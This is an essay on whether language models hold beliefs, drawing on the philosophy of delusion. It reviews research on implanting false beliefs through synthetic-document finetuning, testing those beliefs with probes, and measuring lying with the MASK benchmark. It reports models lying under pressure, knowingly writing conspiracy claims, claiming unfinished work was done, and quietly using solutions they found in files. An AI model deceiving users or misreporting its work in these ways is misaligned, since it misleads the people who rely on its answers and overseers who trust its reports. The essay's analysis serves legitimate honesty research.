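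A model that makes good single decisions may still do badly over a long task. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that Llama 3.1 70B's updating got worse as the interaction went on, with its internal estimates coming to move too little in response to new evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several frontier models became more overconfident during multi-step tasks. In both cases, a model could act consistently on its estimates and still do badly because the estimates had become worse. To distinguish this from a failure to act on beliefs, researchers would have to measure the agent's degree of belief at several points in the task and compare each decision with the belief it held at that moment. They would also need to ask in a copy of the conversation, since asking in the original would remind the agent of the belief when they wanted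 to see whether it would use it unprompted.

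## Does the state connect with other beliefs?

In a single interview, a woman said that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and that he was a patient in the same hospital as she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her case as an example of how a delusion can clash with other things a person says. Anyone who thinks that a man was cremated four years ago can ordinarily work out that he is not in the hospital now.

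Currie and Jureidini use failures like this to argue against doxasticism. Beliefs normally combine to produce further beliefs, and people who notice that two of their beliefs conflict normally give one up or try to reconcile them. Delusions often fit neither pattern, as we would expect if they were imaginings. Currie and Ravenscroft add that when a patient seems to hold two contradictory beliefs, one of them is more plausibly an imagining.

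### Delusions that connect

Noordhof replies that outright contradictions are rare. More often, an observer thinks that a delusion conflicts with the patient's other beliefs, but the patient has reconciled them. J.K., for example, decided that she could still feel her heart beating even though she was dead.

Some delusions connect with much of the rest of a person's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes an account of a woman who was sure that a man loved her and that enemies, including relatives, classmates and neighbours, were keeping them apart. She found messages from him in the colour purple and on the number plates of cars from a certain state.

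Even people with Capgras delusion sometimes work out its consequences in detail. One man took his wife for a former colleague he disliked. He was willing to leave hospital and let her look after him, which seems odd, but when she tried to kiss him he grew angry and brandished his walking stick. He later told his doctor that his wife would not have liked another woman kissing him. Another man, MF, gave up the idea that his wife was an impostor when someone pointed out that the ring he had bought her was engraved with his initials, which required him to connect the delusion with what he knew about the ring. These cases show only that some delusions integrate well with other beliefs.

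### How connected ordinary beliefs are

Healthy people also sometimes fail to connect their beliefs. A man may know that the library is closed on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, and still cycle there to return a book. Noordhof cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who requires only that believers take some of the actions that their beliefs and desires make appropriate.

Nobody could meet a standard of complete consistency. A set of 100 simple statements can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that even checking statements built from "and", "or" and "not" for consistency is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A fair test of integration therefore requires much less. People usually draw the obvious conclusions from a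 belief when the subject comes up, and they usually feel some pressure to respond when shown that two of their beliefs conflict.

Donald Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind into compartments. If a man deceives himself about his failing business, one compartment contains the unwelcome belief that it is failing, along with the principle that one should believe whatever the total evidence supports. The other contains the comforting belief that the business is doing well, but the principle is not applied to that belief. Each compartment is fairly rational, although the man as a whole is not.

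Neil Levy finds a similar conflict in FD, a woman who could not walk or move her left arm after a stroke but said she could walk and clap. Levy thinks FD believed her arm was healthy and also believed, or strongly suspected, that it was not. He points out that people who deny their paralysis often avoid tasks where failure would have serious consequences, and may admit to a lesser problem such as arthritis. If he is right, people can have a delusion and a contradictory belief at once, and Currie and Ravenscroft need a further reason to call one of them an imagining.

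Noordhof objects that Davidson's explanation suits people who want to believe something, whereas many delusions are distressing. Egan and Martin Davies offer an explanation that doesn't need a motive. They think patients accept a delusion as an immediate response to a strange experience, without first weighing it against what they already believe, so it is likely to end up in its own compartment. They also argue that someone who thinks an impostor has replaced her husband should have considered how rarely that happens before she accepted the idea, because once she has accepted it, Bayes' theorem gives her no reason to revise it without new evidence, even if it conflicts with her earlier beliefs.

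Like excusing conditions, compartments need separate evidence, which in FD's case might come from the tasks she avoided.

### When a sentence loses its connections

Poor integration also raises a deeper worry about what a patient's words mean. Davidson held that what someone believes depends partly on what else they believe. If a woman says "my husband is dead" but keeps denying things that follow from this, such as that he has stopped breathing, that she is a widow and that he will miss dinner, we will start to doubt that she means *dead* by "dead". We might then conclude that she does not have the strange belief she seems to express, without having to say that she imagines it.

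John Campbell argues that delusions disturb some of a person's most fundamental beliefs. These "framework propositions" are part of the background against which people check everything else. If a patient's framework differs enough from ours, we may be unable to interpret what he says, or he may be saying the words without understanding them. Bayne and Pacherie reply, much as Noordhof does to Berrios, that people with delusions on a single topic use the same words normally when they talk about other things.

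This is a good reply for most patients. The man with the walking stick said his wife would object to another woman kissing him, which makes sense only if he meant the same thing by "wife" as the rest of us. The worry about meaning is more serious when a speaker infers nothing from a sentence, and researchers have come close to producing such sentences in language models.

### Implanting facts in a model

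Early knowledge-editing methods changed the specific weights that linked, for example, France with Paris, so that the model named Rome as the capital instead. These edits often left the model's answers to related questions unchanged. In a similar finding from 2023, models that had learned a fact in one direction, such as who someone's mother was, often could not recall it in the other, such as who that woman's child was. A person who could say that Rome was the capital of France but draw no conclusions from it would seem to have learned a sentence rather than a fact.

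Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, investigated whether newer methods could do better. They compared how a model treats an implanted falsehood with how it treats what it learned in ordinary training. They used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the model's training data |
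| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

For each claim, they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. This let them deal with obvious follow-up questions, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. They then implanted the claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

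- For prompting, another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- For mechanistic editing, they split the description into single sentences and used a program called AlphaEdit to change the weights in one layer to match.
- For synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote 40,000 documents that presupposed the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made it less likely to bring up the claim when discussing something else.

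### Cakes at 450 degrees

One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how much such a claim influenced models' answers on tasks that never asked about it directly. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task takes several steps of reasoning, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner and so need more maintenance. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

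After either prompting or document finetuning, models used the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from those claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce this effect. The finetuned models also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. A model can therefore learn to assert something without learning to reason from it, and direct questions alone would not have revealed this difference.

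Slocum and colleagues next tested whether models would keep asserting the claims under scrutiny. They told models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that contained one of the claims, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. Prompted models often dropped the claim, while finetuned models mostly kept asserting it unless it was egregiously false, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model.

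In the Kansas example, the finetuned model repeated a false claim even when asked to find the error. About 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but the model said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers said that another model with false beliefs had written this account, and asked what was wrong with it. The finetuned model raised a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model immediately corrected the result.

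Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. It rarely changed its position while reasoning. In one case, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. The researchers also pointed out facts that contradicted a model's implanted claims. The finetuned models generally kept the claims and tried to reconcile them with the facts, often by saying the matter required "a nuanced understanding". People do much the same when they don't want to change their minds, so the models passed the modest test of responding to the conflict, though they responded poorly.

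A rival explanation is that the finetuned models were only pretending, which would make their states more like imaginings than beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. When a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model dropped subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the finetuned models did.

They also trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they later removed the instruction, the models answered truthfully. When they instead warned in the training documents that the contents were false, the models still absorbed every kind of claim except the egregious ones. The pretence experiments are good evidence that ordinary document finetuning does more than teach a role. The results with warnings show that finetuning isn't much like learning from testimony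 either, since a sensible reader would ignore a document marked as false.

### A law of gravity with limited reach

Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two objects falls with the square of the distance between them. The implanted law replaced the square with a cube:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*³.

Under the false law, doubling the distance would divide the force by eight instead of four. The finetuned model used this law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. When they showed finetuned models full descriptions of an egregiously false claim and its true counterpart, the models often chose the true one.

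Part of the explanation may be that the request for criticism hinted to the model that something in the text was wrong, and the law of gravity was an obvious candidate. But the same hint did not change the Kansas result, so the implanted law was also more weakly held or less well connected.

The gravity case resembles a circumscribed delusion because the claim affects only some of what the model does. But the model relied on the false law in its work and rejected it under examination, which is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern. A man with a circumscribed Capgras delusion insists on it when questioned and ignores it in daily life. The model is closer to Dutta's professor, whose marking did not match his stated view of women. Schwitzgebel would probably call both in-between cases.

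The content of the law may also have made full integration impossible. Under an exact inverse-cube law, a planet whose orbit was not perfectly circular would spiral into its star or drift away. A model that drew every conclusion from the law would have to give up most of what it had learned about the solar system. The claim that cakes need a hotter oven conflicts with far fewer facts. Slocum and colleagues classed both claims as egregious, so the number of other facts a claim conflicts with may matter as well as how obviously false it is. They could predict fairly well how deeply a claim would take hold from the probability the original model gave to the false answer.

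This gives some support to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which argues that how much a model's belief depends on context is determined mostly by what the belief is about, not by how the model acquired it. The paper also points out that implanted beliefs raise the same doubts about role play as any others, and that researchers have to check whether a model holds an implanted belief with the same methods they would use for a natural one.

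### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of integration in the models' activations. They trained a standard truth probe on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether something was a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to each implanted claim and the fact it replaced, and counted a success only if the probe classified the claim as true and the fact as false. Both prompted and finetuned models showed this reversal for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

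Prompted models often gave up the claims as soon as somebody challenged them, even though the probe had classed the claims as true. The probe therefore could not distinguish a claim that a model would defend from one that it was only going along with.

A stricter test used "adversarial probes." The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that received no extra training. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. If some feature of the activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths in general, the probe should learn it and be able to use it on the new topic.

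The probes detected most of the false facts. They missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The most plausible falsehoods had therefore become indistinguishable from ordinary knowledge, at least to simple probes like these. The implanted true facts were meant to stop the probes from merely detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

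A successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents contained an unusually high number of words expressing surprise, and one of the probes relied partly on features connected with what is normal or expected. It also used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, such as "what if" questions that defy physics. The model may have stored some implanted claims somewhat like suppositions, which would fit the view that they are imaginings, but the evidence for this is thin.

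### Does a model have to be coherent?

We can criticise a person who believes that Paris is in France and also that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether we can criticise a model in the same way. They call a system *arational* if, as with a toaster, the norms of rationality don't apply to it. If models are arational, a model that contradicts itself breaks none of these norms, and we can't use its contradictions to judge how well it manages its beliefs.

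Hofweber and colleagues think that models that have only been pretrained are generally arational. These models are trained to reproduce the patterns in a body of text full of contradictions, so a model that learned the text well should give contradictory answers. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when the evidence about it conflicts. Further training for truthfulness can give a model's internal states a new purpose, which is to be true. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model whose states have this purpose should avoid having both.

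The same reasoning applies to degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim *p* by asking it whether *p* is the case:

credence(*p*) = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

This leaves out evasive answers. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 that a bridge is open and 0.6 that it is not. These add up to more than 1, which is incoherent. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the bridge is open, the model scores

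(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.45.

If the bridge is closed, the score is 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 if the bridge is open and 0.605 if it is closed. These are more accurate in both cases, so the model could improve its accuracy without learning anything about the bridge. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever the facts are. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

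This argument depends on whether training gives a model the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they think is true, which is not always what is true. A normativist like Hernandez Flowerman could also deny that selecting states for accuracy is enough to make a model subject to a norm. But the argument explains why an implanted belief isn't exempt from the demand for coherence. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, if researchers edit one belief of a truth-seeking model, the model ought to be coherent afterwards, even though the edit was not a rational response to anything.

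Contradictions are also harder to interpret in a model than in a patient, because a model that gives conflicting answers may have failed to be coherent or may have faithfully learned conflicting text. Separating these explanations would require control over the training data. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure, and found that the model's probabilities seemed to reflect how incoherent the text was. So at least some of a model's inconsistency may come from the text it learned from.

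### Putting two facts together

Consistency is only part of integration. People also combine facts they learned on different occasions. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested this in older models. For example, they checked whether a model that said birds have wings and a blackbird is a bird also said that blackbirds have wings. Some models were much more coherent than others, with no clear trend across developers. But a model may have read that blackbirds have wings, so it could give the right answer without inferring anything.

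*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Suppose a model learns from one document that Ann's husband is Tom and from another that Tom was born in Leeds. It has probably never read where Ann's husband was born, so it has to combine the two facts to answer that question. The models could generally do this if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was learned in pretraining.

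More recent models can do more of this without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, posted in January 2026, tests models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The questions used real facts, which may have appeared many times and in many contexts in the pretraining data.

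The ability still seems to develop late and unreliably. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models answered simple questions about a person's birth year almost perfectly. When they had to go through a second person to get the year, only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well leading models would do.

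When models fail, they can often recall both facts but don't connect them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models correctly retrieved the linking item, such as Tom, but their later layers often didn't use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that standard designs answered almost no two-step questions correctly when the linking item had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the linking item explicitly to the second run. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When they trained one on every token, as developers do with ordinary language models, its accuracy rose and then fell. The second step caused the fall, although the model could still recall both facts.

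Few people could name Tesla's element without stopping to think, but we let them work it out and don't conclude that they lack beliefs about Tesla or the periodic table. Similarly, although a model that has both facts and doesn't connect them silently looks compartmentalised, if it can combine them in writing, it has integrated them about as well as many people would. Its failure to connect them silently still matters in tasks where nothing prompts it to write out the connection.

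Training can also spread information broadly but not very logically. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if they were in the nineteenth century, although using an old name for a bird does not imply that it is the nineteenth century. Like the woman who read number plates, such a model has made many connections, so the number of connections is a poor measure of integration unless they also make sense.

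A fairer test would combine invented facts with the practical tasks that Slocum and colleagues used. Researchers could use one set of documents to teach the model that a certain bridge can carry at most ten tonnes, and another to teach it that a haulage firm's lorries weigh twelve. Without mentioning either fact, they would then ask the model to plan the firm's deliveries and let it reason in writing. A driver who knew both facts would usually avoid the bridge.

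## What honesty tests assume about belief

When LA-O tells her doctor that her left hand belongs to someone else, she says something false, but she isn't lying. On the usual definition, people lie when they state something they believe to be false and intend the listener to accept it as true. LA-O thinks her statement is true, so she is making a sincere error. An actor who says on stage that he has killed the king is pretending, since he doesn't intend the audience to accept it as true. A salesman who will say anything to sell a car is indifferent to the truth.

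A lie and a sincere error can be the same sentence. Suppose two shop assistants each tell a customer that a coat is waterproof when it isn't. One misread the label, while the other read it correctly and wants the commission. To tell which of them lied, we have to know what each believed.

The dispute about delusions affects who counts as a liar. Suppose the woman who says her nurses are poisoning her wants to go home, so she tells the doctor that her food is safe. If her delusion is a belief, she is lying, even though the food is safe. If Currie is right that she only imagines the poison, she may believe what she tells the doctor while thinking she is lying. Researchers who count language models' lies face the same difficulty, because they must first decide which of a model's answers expresses its belief.

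### How MASK counts a lie

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying separately from error. They argue that many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy instead, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more. They concede that a model which believes nothing cannot lie. They count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it when nobody is pressing it to deceive and answers related questions consistently.

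The benchmark consists of 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. For each one, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They choose a proposition that they can check, such as whether there are living woolly mammoths in San Diego Zoo.
2. They give the model a "pressure prompt", written by a person, which describes a realistic situation where a false answer would serve some purpose. The model might be writing a press statement or a grant proposal, for instance.
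3. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions.
4. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the proposition. A remark such as "some people say" does not count as a clear answer.
5. If the answer under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, they count it as a lie. They record evasive answers and missing beliefs separately.

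When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

The researchers tested 30 models, all now old. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, and every model stated its belief under pressure in fewer than half. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any run, the rate rose to 42% for Claude and from 45% to 63% for GPT-4o. The same weights therefore often produced a lie in one run and not in another, so it seems better to attribute these lies to instances than to the model.

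Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but had lower honesty scores. The lower scores are partly due to how Ren and colleagues calculate honesty, which is as the percentage of examples in which the model did *not* lie. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but Llama scored higher because it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict in 73% of the examples. Among the examples where a model clearly lied or clearly told the truth, Claude was honest in 64% and Llama in 51%.

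A reader proposed this second calculation in the discussion under *The MASK Benchmark*, the post announcing the work on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that a model that always evades has told no lies, and its score should reflect that. They also acknowledged that some answers they class as evasive may mislead by leaving things out. When they excluded only the examples without a belief, larger models still scored somewhat lower. They say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

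Ren and colleagues define lying partly by intent but did not test for it. They chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone and assumed the intent was present. But in some of these situations, it isn't clear that the model asserts anything. In about a third of the examples in a private test set, the model's task is to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. A speechwriter who drafts a false statement for a minister helps the minister lie and may be equally to blame, but does not tell the lie.

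### Is the neutral answer the belief?

The neutral questions have their own system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." If Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right that the helpful assistant is one persona among many, the researchers are comparing the assistant's answer with what the model says in another role. The comparison is useful because most people who ask a chatbot a question are asking the assistant. But it gives no reason to think that the model believes the assistant's answer rather than the other one.

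The neutral answer has to pass only part of the inferential integration test, and neither of the other two tests for belief. Asking the same question three times mainly detects randomness, because a system that merely reacts to wording will give the same answer to the same words. The two related questions are more informative. A model that answered all five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would seem to have a consistent belief only one time in 16. However, Slocum and colleagues found that a model can do well on direct questions and still be poor at using the answer elsewhere. When the proposition is a number, such as a poverty rate, there are no related questions.

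Nobody has shown that the neutral answers in MASK respond to evidence. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence, so that a change of answer would not reflect a reasonable change of mind. This makes a lie easier to identify, but the results don't show whether the model would revise its neutral answer for a good reason.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model's beliefs guide its actions either. Ren and colleagues illustrate what they mean by belief with a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so gives directions to Paris when someone asks the way to the capital. But they don't give the model any such task for the propositions in the benchmark. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions, which offers some indirect support, but their finding concerns other subjects.

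In one group of examples, the system prompt gives the model some private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers assume that the model believes the private facts, without checking whether it does. In Frankish's terms, the model may only have accepted them as premises for the conversation.

Ren and colleagues checked their method by removing the pressure, for example by taking GPT-4o out of its role, and then asking it about its earlier answers. Excluding evasive answers, GPT-4o's account of whether it had lied agreed with theirs in 83.6% of cases. This is useful evidence that the pressure had not usually changed whatever belief the model had. It is weaker evidence that the model had a belief at all, because its account is just another answer to a direct question.

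A psychiatrist who used the same procedure would ask a patient three times in a quiet room whether her food was poisoned, add two related questions, and conclude from consistent answers of yes that she believed it was. Doxasticists would mostly accept this. Anti-doxasticists would reply that she eats the food, and that her calm, consistent answers are what they are trying to explain. Schwitzgebel would say the same of Juliet, whose sincere statements about race don't match her reactions. Treating consistent answers to neutral questions as beliefs therefore takes one side in the dispute about delusions, though it is a reasonable working assumption without better evidence.

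### A sunbed seller and four readings

Suppose a company that sells sunbeds uses a model to answer customers, and the system prompt tells the model never to discourage a sale. A customer asks whether sunbeds raise the risk of skin cancer, and the model says they don't. When a researcher asks the same model neutrally, it says they do. Under the MASK method, the answer to the customer is a lie, but there are three other possibilities.

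If the answer is a lie, the instance believed all along that sunbeds raise the risk and denied it to mislead the customer. The best evidence would be reasoning, written before the answer, in which the model noted the risk and then decided to hide it. But an output can contradict the reasoning without being a lie. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes a model that acknowledged in its reasoning that an advertisement would be illegal and then wrote it anyway. The paper treats this as dishonesty, but a person can knowingly write an illegal advertisement without saying anything they believe to be false.

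Researchers can also test intent. Ward and colleagues propose testing whether a model intended an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the response changes. Suppose a model tells a user who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it suggests aspirin instead once it is told that an ambulance is on the way, it was aiming to get the ambulance called. In the sunbed case, the researcher could add that this customer will go on thinking sunbeds are harmless whatever anyone tells her. If the model then admits the risk, it probably denied it earlier to make her think sunbeds are harmless. If it still denies the risk, the result is harder to interpret, because a habitual liar might do that too.

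The instance's belief may instead have changed. Perhaps the system prompt mentions a new lamp that filters out harmful rays, and the instance believed this. To check, the researcher could continue the conversation by asking for a confidential list of health risks for the company's insurer. An instance that had changed its mind would leave out skin cancer, while one that had lied to the customer would have no obvious reason to leave it out.

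A third possibility is that the model is playing a salesman and doesn't mean anyone to accept what it says. If the customer mentioned that she had had a melanoma removed, and the model immediately dropped the sales talk and warned her, that would favour pretence. The models that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend often gave up a false claim when it would have caused real harm. The warning wouldn't be conclusive, because some liars would also stop to prevent harm. Playing a part also doesn't excuse a speaker whose audience doesn't know about the act, so a con man who poses as a doctor is still lying to his patients.

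Finally, the model may have no belief about sunbeds, only a tendency to produce one sentence after some prompts and a different one after others. The researcher could test this by rewording the neutral question to ask about "indoor tanning" or "UV lamps", and by setting tasks that depend on the answer, such as writing advice for a school. If the model's answers varied as much among these neutral requests as between the neutral question and the sales conversation, the model would have no stable belief to contradict. If nearly all of them treated sunbeds as dangerous, it would be hard to maintain that the model has no belief about sunbeds, unless one thinks that models cannot have beliefs however they behave.

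### Newer scores

Many later models have done much better on MASK. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025 and based on a private set of 500 examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95%, and the top model scored 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69% in a separate run reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), so the scores seem fairly repeatable.

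The score includes every response that isn't a lie, even if the model was evasive or had no clear belief. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a newer copy of the leaderboard, reports that such responses make up about 25% to 35% of the total. A model that scored 96% could have lied in 4% of cases, evaded or had no clear belief in 30%, and stated its belief in only 66%.

Progress has also been uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports a lower rate than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When steered by a system prompt, the model was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but went along with them,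 partly because it judged them "low-harm".

This reasoning is fairly good evidence against two of the four readings. The model hadn't changed its mind, and it plainly represented the claim as false. But the reasoning doesn't settle whether the model was lying or playing a part. Someone who writes a moon-landing conspiracy theory on request, thinking it harmless, may not expect anyone to believe it.

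Anthropic also had other models investigate Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated scenarios, where it appeared somewhat more honest than earlier models. For example, it less often claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't. The two results are compatible, because a model can be readier to write falsehoods on request and less inclined to mislead users on its own initiative. The second kind of test also depends less on a neutral question. If a coding agent says that all its tests passed, researchers can compare this with the record of what it did, which is usually in the agent's own context. They still have to rule out that the agent misread the record before they call the statement a lie.

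A model can mislead a user without saying anything false. Anthropic gave models coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files. 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user. MASK would not detect this because it covers only explicit falsehoods.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of lying on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27%, "possibly due to improved instruction-following". Anthropic, by contrast, partly attributed Mythos 5.1's lower honesty score to its willingness to follow system prompts. Following instructions can evidently raise or lower the score, perhaps depending on which instructions a model gives most weight.

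xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then gives a rate of only 0.67%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* a rate of 1.90%. These figures come from a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. We can't tell how much of the drop from 27% comes from the new models and how much from the new grading. The correction is sensible for a model that knows it is writing a play. But xAI describes the exception in terms of what the model is aware of, without mentioning the audience, and the sunbed customer has no idea that anyone is playing a part.

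How a dishonesty score is interpreted affects decisions about whether to release a model. According to a critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had set a 50% limit for dishonesty on MASK, and a week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI had already argued in the model card that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. This defence is stronger if the score measures a readiness to play along with odd requests than if it measures a readiness to deceive, since a coding agent that lies about its work can do a lot of damage.

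### Do chatbots "bullshit"?

*On Bullshit* (1986), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, defines bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Several writers think the term "bullshit" describes chatbots better than "lying" or "error" does.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the cause to training on human approval. Human raters reward answers that are fluent, helpful and pleasant in tone, but according to the paper none of these qualities "encode truth". A model trained to please them would therefore produce whatever impresses its audience and be right only incidentally.

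One reply is that this argument infers what a model does from what it was trained to do, which is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A history student who works only for a strict teacher's approval may still come to care about getting the dates right. Raters also penalise errors they notice, and some other training rewards accuracy directly. So truth does count for something in training, though it may count for little where raters can't check.

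*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers evidence in place of this general argument. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" that measures how indifferent a model is to the truth, and reports greater indifference in models that have had approval training. It also found more "paltering" in these models, which means misleading people with true statements, as when someone selling a fund says that it has risen three years running and omits that it nearly collapsed the year before. But a speaker who chooses true statements because they will mislead is not indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, and seems more like a liar who avoids saying anything false.

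The same paper describes a distinction, drawn in 2024, between "hard" and "soft" bullshit. Hard bullshit is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, so only something with intentions can produce it. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, so even a misprinted bus timetable might qualify, because it can't care about truth. Calling a model's output soft bullshit therefore doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs that it ignores or has no beliefs.

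*Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that the charge of bullshit fits well with the view that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions, but that it doesn't apply to everything they say. We don't expect an apology to be true in the way we expect an assertion to be, so it makes little sense to complain that a chatbot apologised without regard to truth. One could widen Frankfurt's definition to cover apologies, but then "bullshit" would mean something else.

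To show that a model is indifferent to the truth on some topic, researchers must estimate what it takes to be true and check whether its statements depend on that. Researchers who study lies also have to identify the model's beliefs. MASK can't distinguish indifference from lying, because it nearly always pressures the model towards a falsehood. For example, a model that would say anything to please a sunbed company and a model that knowingly deceives the company's customers would both deny the risk.

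Researchers could separate them by reversing the pressure. They could have the model work for a maker of sun cream, which wants customers to hear that sunbeds cause cancer, and compare its answers with those it gave for the sunbed company. A model indifferent to the truth would go along with both employers equally readily. If the model almost always told the truth for the sun cream maker but resisted the sunbed company in half the conversations, the truth would be affecting its answers. Sturgeon and colleagues' results with historical characters suggest that it often does, since Llama defended Darwin's true opinions far more often than his mistakes. "Bullshit" may still be the right word for particular answers, such as flattery about a user's business plan when the model has no settled view of it.

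### Consequences for honesty training

The positions in the debate about delusions have different implications for anyone who trains or tests a model for honesty.

| What the outputs express | What a false output is | What honesty training can aim at | What a MASK score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | An error if the model believes it; a lie if the model disbelieves it and means to mislead | Getting the model to say what it believes | How often the model avoids contradicting its beliefs under pressure, if neutral answers express them |
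| Imaginings or acceptances | A line in a role, or a conclusion from a borrowed premise | Getting the model to say when it is in a role, and to step out of it when someone relies on the answer | How well the assistant's answers hold up when a prompt supplies another role or premise |
| In-between states | Neither clearly a lie nor clearly an error | Bringing what the model says, decides and infers into line across situations | One part of a longer description of the model's dispositions |
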